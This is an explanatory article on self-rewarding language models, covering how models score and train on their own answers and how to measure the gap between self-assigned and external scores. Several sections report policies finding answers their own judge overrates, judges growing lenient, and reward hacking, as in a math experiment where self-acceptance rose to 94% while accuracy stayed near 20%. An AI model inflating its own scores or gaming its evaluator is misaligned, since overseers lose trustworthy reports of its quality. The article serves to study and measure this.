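# The Gap Between Self-Assigned and External Quality Scores in Self-Rewarding Language Models

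## How does a self-rewarding round work?

Self-rewarding training is a way to improve a language model without having people rate its answers. The model writes several answers to a prompt, scores them itself, and is then trained to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This cycle is called a round (many papers call it an iteration), and the next round starts with the updated model. Within a round, the same model is the policy when it writes answers and the judge when it scores them.

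A model's average score for its own answers can rise every round because the answers improve, because the judge becomes more lenient, or because the policy finds a kind of answer that the judge overrates. Telling these apart requires rating the same answers from outside the loop. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, did this for a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on grade-school math problems. After training on its own verdicts, the model accepted 94% of its answers as correct, up from 72%. Checked against an answer key that Zhou had kept out of training, about 20% were correct both before and after. The self-favoring gap is the average self-assigned score minus the average external score, for the same answers and on the same scale. After training, it was 74 percentage points. To keep accuracy low, Zhou had the model answer in a format that suppresses step-by-step reasoning,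 so this result doesn't indicate how large the gap would be in ordinary training.

### From prompt to preference pair

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) named the procedure in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They started with Llama 2 70B, a Meta model not yet trained to follow instructions. Since the loop needs a model that can both answer and judge, they first fine-tuned it (trained it to imitate examples) on two small sets. One held 3,200 prompts with human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. The other held 1,630 examples of judging, written by a version of the model fine-tuned only on the answers. The researchers kept only judgments whose scores put the answers in the same order as human rankers had, and they discarded some that gave a 4 because that score was so common. Human opinion enters the process only during this initial training.

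A round begins with new prompts, which in the main experiments are generated from eight examples by a separate, fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B. The model in training then generates four answers to each prompt, with some randomness in word choice so that the answers differ, and evaluates each answer using a judge prompt.

The judging prompt has the judge score each answer out of five, adding one point at a time. The first point is for relevance, the second for covering a substantial part of the question, and the third for addressing the basics usefully. The fourth is for being well organized and clearly written from an AI assistant's perspective, and the fifth for being tailored to the question, with expert knowledge and nothing superfluous. The judge writes a justification of up to 100 words before giving the total. No point is specifically for correctness, though "expert knowledge" comes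 close.

The wording of the prompt greatly affects how well the model's scores match human rankings. Yuan and colleagues compared the additive prompt with one that used the same five-point scale but described each grade as a separate category. The model fine-tuned on answers alone put pairs of answers in the human order 65.1% of the time with the additive prompt and 26.6% of the time with the other.

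The model's score for the same answer can vary, so it judges each answer three times and the scores are averaged. Scores of 4, 4 and 5, for example, average 4.33. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of the four answers form a preference pair, and the other two are discarded. If the highest and lowest scores are equal, the prompt yields no pair. The first round produced 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. When the researchers left out the judging examples, the model often broke the required format or gave a score of 4, and the first round produced only 541 pairs.

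A preference pair records only which of two answers scored higher, so a win of 5 to 4.67 has the same effect on training as a win of 3 to 1. A judge that added half a point to every score would produce the same pairs, at least until scores reached the maximum of 5 and answers began to tie. The overall level of self-assigned scores can therefore drift without changing the training data.

### What DPO does with a pair

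The training step is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed for human preferences. Earlier methods fitted a separate reward model to the preferences and then used reinforcement learning to raise the reward. DPO skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly, by reducing this quantity for each pair:

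loss = −log σ( β × (log w − log l) )

Here w is the probability that the model in training assigns to the preferred answer, divided by the probability that a fixed reference model assigns to it. The reference is normally the model as it was when training began. The ratio l is defined the same way for the rejected answer. The logistic function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely training keeps the model to the reference. Yuan and colleagues set β to 0.1.

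At the start of training, both ratios equal 1 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.63. Pairs that the model, relative to the reference, still ranks in the wrong order have the strongest effect on training.

The rejected answers seem to help the model improve. Yuan and colleagues also tried training without them, adding 11,254 answers with a perfect self-assigned score to the fine-tuning data, and found no improvement over the starting model.

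DPO also changes the judge, because the judge and the policy are the same network. The new pairs consist of answers to ordinary prompts, so they don't directly train the model to judge. Yuan and colleagues suppose that whatever makes the model better at following instructions also makes it better at following the judge prompt. They may be right, but the judge still changes along with the answers it scores, so an average of 4.5 in one round may not represent the same quality as 4.5 in the next.

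### A third role, the meta-judge

Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025; preprint 2024) deliberately train the judge in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*. They worried that if the judge did not improve along with the policy, it would soon stop being useful or would encourage reward hacking, where the measured reward rises without the quality it should measure. They therefore give the same model a third role, meta-judge, in which it compares two judgments of one answer and picks the more accurate one.

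The starting model is Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model that already follows instructions, fine-tuned on the judging examples from the earlier work. Each of the four rounds uses 5,000 prompts. The model writes seven answers per prompt and judges each one eleven times. The average of the valid scores determines which answers form a pair, with an added rule to keep answers from growing longer.

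To train the judge, Wu and colleagues select, for each prompt, the answer whose eleven scores vary most. The meta-judge compares the judgments of that answer in up to 55 pairs. It compares each pair in both orders, since models of this kind tend to favor a text for its position, and a win in the favored position counts for less. Each judgment then gets an Elo score, as in chess ratings. These are the scores that best fit the recorded wins, assuming that a judgment with a lead of d wins with probability e^d / (1 + e^d). A lead of 1 means a 73% chance of winning. The judgments with the highest and lowest Elo scores become a pair, and DPO trains on it just as it does on a pair of answers.

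The model makes all of these comparisons itself. If it has a mistaken idea of what a good judgment looks like, the meta-judge has no outside source to correct it with.

Only the first two rounds include judge training; the third and fourth use only pairs of answers. Wu and colleagues report that the meta-judge's position bias persisted despite the double reading and hindered further improvement in the third round.

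The two papers number their models differently, so comparing models with the same number will be off by one round. In the first paper, M1 is the fine-tuned seed model, which has not yet been trained on its own scores. In the second, M1 has already been through one round of DPO. The first paper's "three iterations" therefore contain two self-rewarding rounds.

| Model | Yuan and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
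|---|---|---|
| M0 | Llama 2 70B before fine-tuning | no such label |
| M1 | fine-tuned seed model, no DPO yet | after one round of DPO |
| M2 | after one round of DPO | after two rounds |
| M3 | after two rounds | after three rounds |
| M4 | no such model | after four rounds |

### Self-rewarding as reinforcement learning

A later form of the method does not use preference pairs. In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe it as three repeated steps: sample several answers from the current policy, derive a reward for each from the model's own outputs, and update the policy on those rewards. The reward can be the model's judgment of an answer, the agreement among its samples, or its confidence in the answer.

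In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, by Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), the policy, Qwen 2.5 7B, solves arithmetic puzzles and integrals. A second copy of the model gives each solution a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" without seeing a reference answer. This judge reads only the final answer, so the policy cannot persuade it with an explanation. The judge also stays fixed throughout, which makes the results easier to interpret than those of a loop in which the judge changes too. If it accepts more answers, either the answers have improved or the policy has found ones that fool it, since a fixed judge cannot become more lenient. In *AudioRSI* (2026), which deals with reasoning about sound recordings, the judge is also a copy of the policy, but it compares each line of reasoning with a reference attempt. The policy earns reward both for the judge's preference and for a correct final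 answer.

Rewards based on agreement don't require a judge. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) have the model answer the same question 64 times and treat the most frequent answer as correct. Samples that match it get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. If most of the samples share a mistake, they get a reward of 1 and the correct samples get 0.

At least two of these three projects, those by Simonds and colleagues and by Zuo and colleagues, turn rewards into updates with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO samples a group of answers to one question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Answers above the average become more likely and those below it less likely, so here too an answer's reward matters only relative to the others in its group.

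### Where an external score comes from

An external score can come from people, from a judge model outside the loop, or from an answer key. Yuan and colleagues used the first two. GPT-4 compared different models' answers to 256 test prompts, judging each pair in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie. The researchers also rated answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them. Three people rated each pair, and the majority decided. People are the authority on whether an answer helps people, but they are slow, so human samples are typically smaller. A judge model can rate thousands of answers, though it may share some biases with the model being evaluated.

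An answer key does not depend on anyone's taste, but it exists only for questions with short, checkable answers, and it can be too strict. Simonds and colleagues checked the integrals with software, but it rejected correct mathematics that the model had written in faulty syntax, so they graded the final results by hand. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) combines all three sources for short factual questions. It counts an answer as right if either the key or an audit by Sonnet, an Anthropic model, accepts it. Human annotators agreed with the audit on 93% of items.

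### The gap and self-preference

A large body of related research studies self-preference, which *Beyond the Surface* (2025) defines as a model's tendency to favor its own responses when it acts as judge. Unlike self-preference, which involves a comparison with others' answers, the self-favoring gap involves only the scores a model gives its own answers and the quality of those answers.

A gap between self-assigned and external scores can occur without self-preference. For example, a judge that scores every answer one point too high, whoever wrote it, has a gap of one point but doesn't favor its own answers. Self-preference can also occur without a gap, if the judge scores its own answers fairly and everyone else's too low.

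A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so measuring self-preference also requires an external measure of quality. *Play Favorites* (2025) warns that without a measure of actual quality, such as human scores, comparing a model's own answers with those of other models can show a bias that does not exist. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) takes the average probability that a judge votes for its own answer and subtracts the share of cases in which that answer is better. If a judge votes for its own answer 70% of the time and that answer is better 65% of the time, the bias is five percentage points.

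In a self-rewarding loop, a uniform bonus for the model's own work would have little effect on training. The same model writes both answers in every preference pair, so the bonus cancels out, although it would still inflate the average score and therefore the gap. The gap can also widen without any favoritism. Zhou showed the wrong answers from the math experiment to judges from the Llama and Gemma families, which hadn't written them, and these judges also accepted a larger share of the wrong answers written after training than of those written before.

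## How is the gap calculated?

The self-favoring gap at round t is:

gap(t) = average self-assigned score − average external score

Its drift is the change since round 0, before the model has trained on any of its own scores:

drift(t) = gap(t) − gap(0)

Suppose a model scores its own answers at 3.8 out of 5 on average before training and 4.5 after two rounds, while people's ratings go from 3.2 to 3.4. The gap grows from 0.6 to 1.1 points, a drift of 0.5, because the model's scores rise by 0.7 and people's ratings by only 0.2.

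*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu et al., 2024) defines the gap in the same way and calls it bias. The paper measures it during self-refinement, in which a model criticizes its answer, revises it, and keeps the revision only if its own score goes up. This isn't self-rewarding training, because the model's weights don't change. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini translated sentences from Yoruba into English and refined the translations ten times. A perfect translation scores 0, and each minor error subtracts 1 point and each major error 5, down to a minimum of −25. A graduate student scored 50 examples by the same rules.

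| Model | Self-assigned score, before → after | Human score, before → after | Gap, before → after | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −6.9 → −0.5 | −15.0 → −15.1 | 8.1 → 14.6 | 6.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | −2.6 → 0.0 | −22.2 → −21.9 | 19.6 → 21.9 | 2.3 |
| Gemini | −8.9 → −0.7 | −17.3 → −18.3 | 8.4 → 17.6 | 9.2 |

(Xu and colleagues give Gemini's starting gap as 9.6, but the averages they list work out to 8.4.)

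GPT-3.5 has the largest gap and the smallest drift. The average score it gave its own translations began only 2.6 points below the top of the scale, so refinement explains little of its gap. That average also had almost no room to rise, so the small drift doesn't show that GPT-3.5 resists inflation.

### Why drift matters more than the gap

Self-rewarding training can't have caused a gap that already existed at round 0. The model may be a lenient judge, or the external rater a strict one. A constant difference like this adds the same amount to the gap in every round, so subtracting the round-0 gap to get the drift removes it. In Zhou's math experiment, for example, the gap was 51 points before the model trained on its own verdicts and 74 points afterward, so the drift was 23 points.

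*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) relies on the same cancellation to test whether fine-tuning has changed a model's behavior. An AI judge rates the model before and after, and its biases cancel as long as they are the same both times. The ratings will still miss a change that falls entirely within the judge's blind spots, such as an increase in a flaw it can't recognize. For the biases to cancel in a self-rewarding loop, the external rater has to stay the same in every round. The model's own judging may change, since that is part of what the drift should measure.

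Subtraction removes a constant offset, but it doesn't remove a difference in how strongly two raters respond to quality. *Play Favorites* handles this with a regression. Without its terms for model families and for different aspects of quality, it looks like this:

judge's score = leniency + β × external score + self-bias (for the judge's own answers only)

β is how many points the judge's score rises when the external score rises by one point. The regression also includes other models' answers to separate self-bias from leniency, which raises every score. In the paper's illustration, β is 0.8, the self-bias is 0.25 and there is no leniency. An answer with an external score of 0.5 gets 0.4 if another model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge wrote it.

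Suppose training raises the external score of the judge's own answers from 0.5 to 0.7. The judge gives them 0.81, so the gap shrinks from 0.15 to 0.11 even though the judge hasn't changed. When β is below 1, better answers always lower the drift, which can hide a growing self-bias. To estimate the self-bias itself, researchers would also need to have the model score other models' answers in every round.

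### Putting both scores on one scale

The model may score answers out of 5 while people rate them out of 7. Rescaling one set of scores gives both the same range, but a 4 from the model may still mean something different from a 4 from a person.

Xu and colleagues had human ratings for only a small part of their translations, so they scored the rest with BLEURT, a program that compares a translation with a reference translation and gives a score of roughly 0 to 1. To convert these scores to the human scale, they took 28,125 translations that had both a BLEURT score and a human rating, sorted the two lists separately, and matched the values at each percentile. For example, if 30% of the BLEURT scores lay below 0.6 and 30% of the human ratings lay below −8, a BLEURT score of 0.6 would become −8. This method, called quantile mapping, keeps the translations in the same order.

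The same method would work for self-assigned scores. The round-0 model scores a fixed set of answers that people have already rated, and researchers fit a mapping from its scores to the human ones. They then apply that mapping, unchanged, to the scores of every later round. On the fixed set, the gap at round 0 is zero by construction, so its level no longer measures how lenient the model was at the start, but its drift over later rounds is still useful.

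Fitting a new mapping to each round's answers would erase the drift, because the mapped scores would have the same distribution, and so the same average, as the human ratings in every round, however lenient the judge had become. Refitting the mapping after each new judge has rescored the fixed set would also remove any general increase in leniency. Standardizing has a similar effect. Subtracting each round's average and dividing by its standard deviation makes both raters average zero in every round. GRPO does this to the rewards in each group of samples, so anyone measuring drift in such a run needs the raw rewards.

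The answers also have to be selected the same way each time. Xu and colleagues had LLaMA2-7B write several translations of each sentence and measured the gap on the one it scored highest. The gap was 8.8 points with one translation per sentence, 14.1 with the best of four, and 20.9 with the best of 32, without any training in between. Picking the top-scoring answer favors answers that the model overrates, so a gap for all sampled answers in one round isn't comparable with a gap for only the top-scoring answers in another.

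### Score level and rank agreement

The gap is a difference in average scores, so it can change independently of rank agreement, which depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose people give four answers, A to D, scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the model gives them 3, 4, 2 and 1. Both averages are 2.5, so the gap is zero, but the model has A and B in the wrong order.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that both raters put in the same order, here five out of six, or 83%. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs, here (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. Spearman's correlation is the correlation between the two raters' ranks, here 0.8. Both coefficients run from −1, for reversed order, to 1, for identical order. Exact match, a stricter measure, is the share of prompts for which both raters give the same full order,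 and this prompt would not count as a match.

The next table shows what happens when the model adds points to all four of its scores, up to the maximum of 5.

| Points added | A | B | C | D | Gap | DPO pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | B over D |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | B over D |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1.75 | A or B over D |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | none |

The first added point widens the gap from 0 to 1 but doesn't change any of the rank measures or the training pair. With the second, A also reaches the maximum and ties with B. After four points, all the answers have the same score. A model that scored the same answers 1, 2, 3 and 4 would be worse for training. Its gap would be zero, but every pair would be in the wrong order, so DPO would teach it to prefer the worst answer.

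In each round, Yuan and colleagues measured how well the model's rankings of Open Assistant answers agreed with people's rankings. Pairwise accuracy rose from 78.7% for the fine-tuned seed model to 80.4% after one self-rewarding round and 81.7% after two. Spearman's correlation rose from 0.279 to 0.331 and then 0.349, and Kendall's τ rose from 0.253 to 0.315 and then 0.324. The model got somewhat better at ordering answers, but these figures don't measure whether its scores also went up. They also don't cover the model's own answers, which it could have come to overrate while ranking the Open Assistant answers better.

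Results like these also depend on how researchers count ties. Without ties, Kendall's τ is twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1, so an accuracy of 78.7% would give a τ of about 0.57, more than double the reported 0.253. The reported τ is probably lower because the judge gave many answers equal scores, which the two measures treat differently.

### Answers that are right or wrong

When an answer key exists, the external average is the accuracy, the share of answers that are correct. The self-assigned average is the pass rate, the share that the model accepts as correct. Zhou derives the gap from the judge's false-positive rate and its false-negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that the judge rejects.

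The accepted answers are the correct ones that the judge doesn't reject, plus the wrong ones that it lets through:

pass rate = accuracy × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

Subtracting the accuracy from both sides gives the gap:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate

After training on its own verdicts, Zhou's model had an accuracy of 0.202 and a false-positive rate of 0.906, meaning it accepted 90.6% of wrong answers. Its acceptance rate for correct answers was 0.059 higher, at 0.965, which gives a false-negative rate of 0.035. Out of 1,000 answers, 202 are correct and the judge accepts 195 of them. It also accepts 723 of the 798 wrong answers, for a total of 918. The gap is therefore 0.918 − 0.202, or about 0.72. Zhou reports a slightly larger gap of 0.74 because that figure is an average over three training runs, whereas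 these error rates come from one of them.

The false-positive rate can't exceed 1, and the false-negative term only lowers the result, so the gap is at most 1 − accuracy, which is 0.798 here. Zhou calls this bound falsifiable, but it follows from the definitions, since no judge can pass more than 100% of the answers. An experiment could exceed the bound only if the bound were calculated from the accuracy before training and accuracy then fell. The bound is still useful for comparing tasks, because a 10-point gap is two-thirds of the maximum when accuracy is 85% and one-eighth when it is 20%.

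*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same relation to find where the gap changes sign. This threshold is the accuracy that equals the false-positive rate divided by the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates. In the paper's example, a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, so the threshold is 0.3 / 0.4 = 75%. The judge's pass rate is too high when accuracy is below 75% and too low when it is above. For Zhou's model after training, the threshold is 96%.

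A change in accuracy can therefore change the gap even when the judge's error rates stay the same. In this example, if accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, the gap goes from +10 points to −2. This is the effect of β in the *Play Favorites* regression, where β is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, or 0.6 here. Reporting both error rates next to the drift shows whether the judge or the accuracy has changed.

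Lee and colleagues also solve the equation for accuracy, so that researchers can estimate it from the pass rate:

accuracy = (pass rate − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate)

The error rates come from a sample of human-labeled answers. This correction quickly becomes fragile in a self-rewarding loop. Its denominator is the difference between the judge's acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers, which fell from 0.313 to 0.059 in Zhou's experiment. Dividing by 0.059 turns an error of one percentage point in the pass rate into an error of 17 points in the estimated accuracy. The error rates also change from round to round, so each round needs its own labeled sample, and it is then simpler to calculate the accuracy directly from that sample.

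### Noise, coupling and skew

Tan and colleagues describe errors in self-assigned rewards with three measures. Each uses the samples the policy generates for one question. Two of them compare the training reward with the reward an answer key would give, which is 1 for a correct sample and 0 for a wrong one.

- Reward noise is the average absolute difference between the reward used and the answer key's reward.
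- Policy–reward coupling is 1 minus the average absolute difference between the reward used and the reward the policy would assign by its own rule, such as a majority vote among its samples. A value of 1 means that the rewards follow the policy's own view completely.
- Skew shows whether rewards are more often too high or too low. It is U / O − a / (1 − a), where U is the average amount by which rewards fall short of the answer key's, O is the average amount by which they exceed it, and a is the accuracy. Negative values mean a skew toward over-reward.

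The term a / (1 − a) is the value that U / O would have if the reward rule misjudged correct and wrong samples equally often. The first and third measures are closely related to the gap. Noise is O + U and the gap is O − U, so a very noisy reward rule can have no gap if its errors in the two directions cancel out.

In this example, a model answers two questions eight times each, and a majority vote sets the rewards. On question 1, all eight samples are correct. On question 2, six samples give the same wrong answer, one gives a different wrong answer, and one is correct. The vote gives those six samples a reward of 1 and the other two 0.

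| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Both pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.125 | 0.563 |
| Average reward | 1 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| Gap | 0 | 0.625 | 0.313 |
| Reward noise | 0 | 0.875 | 0.438 |
| Coupling | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Skew | undefined (0/0) | +0.02 | −1.12 |

Coupling is 1 on both questions because the reward is the policy's own majority vote. This is harmful only on question 2, where the majority is wrong, so Tan and colleagues also report coupling separately for questions the majority gets right and questions it gets wrong.

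The skew for question 2 is slightly positive, which nominally means under-reward, because the sign depends on error rates rather than counts. The vote missed the only correct sample (100%) and rewarded six of the seven wrong ones (86%). With both questions pooled, it missed one of nine correct samples and rewarded six of seven wrong ones, so the skew is clearly toward over-reward.

Tan and colleagues define all three measures for a single question and don't state how they combine questions. The method doesn't affect noise or coupling as long as every question has the same number of samples, but it can reverse the sign of the skew. Under majority voting, the skew of a single question can't be negative. If the majority is right, there are no errors and the ratio is 0/0. If the majority is wrong, every correct sample goes unrewarded, so the error rate for correct samples is 100%, and the rate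 for wrong samples can't be higher. Tan and colleagues find a negative skew, toward over-reward, for majority voting, so they presumably pooled questions before taking the ratio. Reporting O and U separately would avoid the ambiguity.

### How many answers need a rating?

A gap calculated from a sample of answers is an estimate. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the individual differences (self-assigned minus external score) divided by the square root of the number of answers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error with every result. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimated gap.

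The table gives the margins for two cases. In the first, scores are on a five-point scale and the differences have an assumed standard deviation of 1 point. In the second, answers are right or wrong and the judge has the error rates of Zhou's model after training.

| Rated answers | Gap on a five-point scale | Gap for right-or-wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±0.28 points | ±13 percentage points |
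| 200 | ±0.14 points | ±6 percentage points |
| 1,000 | ±0.06 points | ±3 percentage points |

Fifty answers are enough to detect a gap of 70 percentage points, but not a drift of a few tenths of a point. The drift is also less certain than either of the gaps used to calculate it. If each round uses different prompts, its margin of error is about 1.4 times that of a single gap, or ±0.39 points with 50 answers per round and ±0.20 with 200.

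Rating answers to the same prompts in every round reduces this uncertainty. A model tends to overrate its answers to some prompts more than others, for instance because they are harder, and much of that variation drops out when researchers calculate the change for each prompt. Miller's formula for such paired comparisons is:

SE(drift) = √(SE₀² + SEₜ² − 2 × r × SE₀ × SEₜ)

SE₀ and SEₜ are the standard errors of the two gaps, and r is the correlation across prompts between the differences in the two rounds. If r is 0.5 and the two standard errors are equal, the variance halves and the margins return to those in the table. Miller's example gives a reduction of a third for this correlation, but the formula gives a half. Under the same assumptions, detecting a drift of 0.2 points 80% of the time takes about 200 prompts if both rounds use the same prompts, or about 400 per round if they use different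 ones.

Xu and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the human-rated gaps in the translation results above. If the differences for individual translations had a standard deviation of 8 points and each gap was calculated from 50 translations, the drift would have a margin of error of about ±3.1 points without pairing. The drifts of GPT-4 and Gemini would be well outside that margin, but GPT-3.5's drift of 2.3 points would be within it.

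Ratings of several answers to the same prompt aren't fully independent. Suppose researchers rate four answers to each of 50 prompts, and the differences between self-assigned and external scores have a correlation of 0.5 within each prompt. The 200 ratings then carry about as much information as 80 independent ones. Miller found that accounting for this correlation could triple the standard errors on real benchmarks with related questions. For a fixed number of ratings, using more prompts is therefore usually better than rating more answers per prompt.

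Kaplan adds a check that requires no assumptions about standard deviations. Researchers draw two independent sets of answers from the same unchanged model and calculate the drift between them. The true drift is zero, so any drift they measure comes from chance. In Kaplan's own measurements, most of the noise came from variation in the tested model's answers rather than from the AI judge, so asking more questions improved precision more than a better judge would have.

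## Do external ratings rise along with the model's own scores?

In most experiments, external ratings rise along with the model's own scores, at least for the first few rounds. Outside judges usually prefer the answers a model writes after self-rewarding training to those it wrote before. Some of the rise in self-assigned scores can therefore reflect real improvement.

### Win rates in the two original experiments

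Yuan and colleagues tested their Llama 2 70B models in 2024 on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 everyday prompts. GPT-4 compares each answer with one by GPT-4 Turbo, and the tested model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. The win rate rose from 9.9% before the first self-rewarding round to 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two.

GPT-4 also compared successive models directly on the 256 test prompts. After the first round of training, the model won 55.5% of comparisons with its predecessor and lost 11.7%; the rest were ties. After the second round, it won 47.7% and lost 12.5%. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10, the average score rose from 6.78 to 7.01 after the first round and to 7.25 after the second.

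Scores fell on seven of the nine benchmarks with answer keys that Yuan and colleagues list, and rose by less than a point on the other two. Over the two rounds, accuracy dropped from 60.3% to 57.7% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and from 35.5% to 31.9% on the factual questions of Natural Questions. Yuan and colleagues describe performance as roughly unchanged and note that their training prompts have little to do with these tasks. GPT-4's ratings of the model's answers to open-ended requests did rise, but the model didn't become more accurate at math or factual recall.

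The human evaluation agreed with GPT-4's. In blind comparisons on 50 prompts, the researchers preferred the model's answers to those of a fixed baseline fine-tuned only on human-written answers, by a wider margin each round. With 50 prompts, the win rate has a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points. The later models also wrote longer answers, so the researchers may have been able to tell which model wrote them. But neither founding paper includes any other human evaluation of the trained models' answers.

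Wu and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge their Llama 3 8B models. They report a length-controlled win rate, which is the win rate after a statistical correction for answer length. It rose from 22.9% for Meta's released model to 25.5% after fine-tuning on judging examples, and then to 39.4% after four rounds. Without the meta-judge, it reached 35.5% after four rounds. At these win rates, 805 prompts give a margin of error of about ±3 points for each, so chance could account for much of the meta-judge's 3.9-point advantage.

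The gains were smaller on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of more difficult questions. The version with the meta-judge rose from 24.2% after the initial fine-tuning to 29.1%. The version without it peaked at 28.2% in the third round and ended at 27.3%. This decline is well within the benchmark's margin of error, about ±2 points.

### Repeating the loop on other models

In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reran the original method on five models as a baseline for their own method. The table shows their results alongside those of the founding papers. All figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, except those in the first row, which are not corrected for length. The judge was a GPT-4 model in the first three rows and GPT-4o in the others, and the starting data also differed, so the numbers are best compared within a row.

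| Model | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B (Yuan and colleagues) | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% | – | – |
| Llama 3 8B, no meta-judge (Wu and colleagues) | 25.5% | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, meta-judge (Wu and colleagues) | 25.5% | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B (Wang and colleagues) | 3.0% | 3.9% | 2.7% | 2.6% | 3.4% |
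| Llama 3.1 8B (Wang and colleagues) | 8.7% | 13.3% | 17.0% | 17.5% | 19.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Wang and colleagues) | 20.0% | 29.4% | 33.5% | 33.1% | 35.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B (Wang and colleagues) | 11.5% | 19.8% | 21.7% | 20.2% | 21.5% |
| Mistral 7B (Wang and colleagues) | 12.7% | 18.0% | 19.0% | 26.2% | 25.5% |

Four of Wang and colleagues' five models improved substantially. The smallest, with three billion parameters, barely changed. It may have been too weak a judge to provide useful preferences, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

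In three of the four models that improved, most of the gain came in the first two rounds. Llama 3.1 8B gained 8.3 points in the first two rounds and 2.9 in the next two, while Qwen2.5 gained nothing after the second. On Arena-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 9.4% to 8.8% in the last round, which is within the margin of error, but the 70B model kept improving, from 13.0% to 38.9% over the four rounds. If self-assigned scores keep rising while external ratings level off, the gap grows fastest in the later rounds, and an experiment that stops after two rounds could miss most of it.

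Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the preference pairs. They had GPT-4o-mini score the preferred and rejected answers from each round, using the same five-point judging prompt as the training loop. For Llama 3.1 8B, the difference between the two scores shrank to about a ninth of its initial size. GPT-4o-mini had come to rate the policy's worst answers nearly as high as its best, so the policy had little left to learn from the pairs.

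A variant of the loop supports this explanation. The model still judges its own answers, but the rejected answer can come from the round-0 model's samples when one of them scores lower. After four rounds, Llama 3.1 8B reached 25.7% with this variant, compared with 19.9% with the ordinary loop. Training on self-assigned scores could evidently still improve the model when the compared answers differed enough.

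Wang and colleagues also replaced the self-judge with Auto-J, a separate model built for judging. After four rounds, the length-controlled win rate on everyday questions was 21.0% with the six-billion-parameter Auto-J and 19.6% with the 13-billion-parameter one, about the same as with self-judging. On Arena-Hard, which has harder questions, the model trained with the larger Auto-J scored 13.8%, compared with 8.8% with self-judging.

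In these experiments, GPT-4o scored the examples from which the models first learned to judge, and the researchers kept only those where its ranking matched the ratings in the original dataset. GPT-4o also graded the benchmarks later. The models may therefore have picked up some of GPT-4o's preferences before they began scoring their own answers, which would make their scores more likely to agree with its grades.

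### Results from 2026

Three papers from 2026 each train a policy on its own judgments and have other models grade the results. They use different amounts of outside data.

*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains Qwen3-8B using only prompts. The model writes four answers to each prompt and compares them in pairs, and an answer's reward is the share of comparisons it wins, adjusted for length. *SERL* also trains the model as a judge by rewarding verdicts that agree with the overall ranking. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 52.4% to 59.9%. With GPT-4o as the judge, the trained model's win rates against the original were 62.8% for news summaries and 61.5% for stories.

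For comparison, Ou and colleagues ran the two older methods on the same model without first fine-tuning it on human-written answers and examples of judging. The original self-rewarding loop ended at 51.3%, slightly below the starting model, and the version with a meta-judge reached 54.7%. The original loop may therefore depend on its initial labeled examples, although a test on one model with one set of training settings can't establish that.

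Researchers can't calculate the self-favoring gap from the rewards in *SERL*. Whenever one answer wins a comparison, another loses it, so apart from the length adjustment, the average reward in a group is the same however good the answers are. To measure the gap, researchers would need the model to score the answers separately on an absolute scale.

*Grad2Reward* by Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) uses more outside information in training. The judge is a frozen copy of the starting policy, and it checks each answer against a ready-made list of criteria for that question. The method divides the reward among the words of the answer according to how strongly each influenced the verdict. Zhang and colleagues trained three policies, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on four sets of medical and scientific questions. Two larger models, from the Qwen and Mistral families, graded the results.

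External ratings were higher than the starting model's in all 24 combinations of policy, question set and grader. The average gain was 6.6 points out of 100 with the Qwen grader and 4.8 with the Mistral grader, and the gain was larger with Qwen in all 12 direct comparisons. The size of an external improvement, and of any gap calculated from it, therefore depends on which outside model does the grading.

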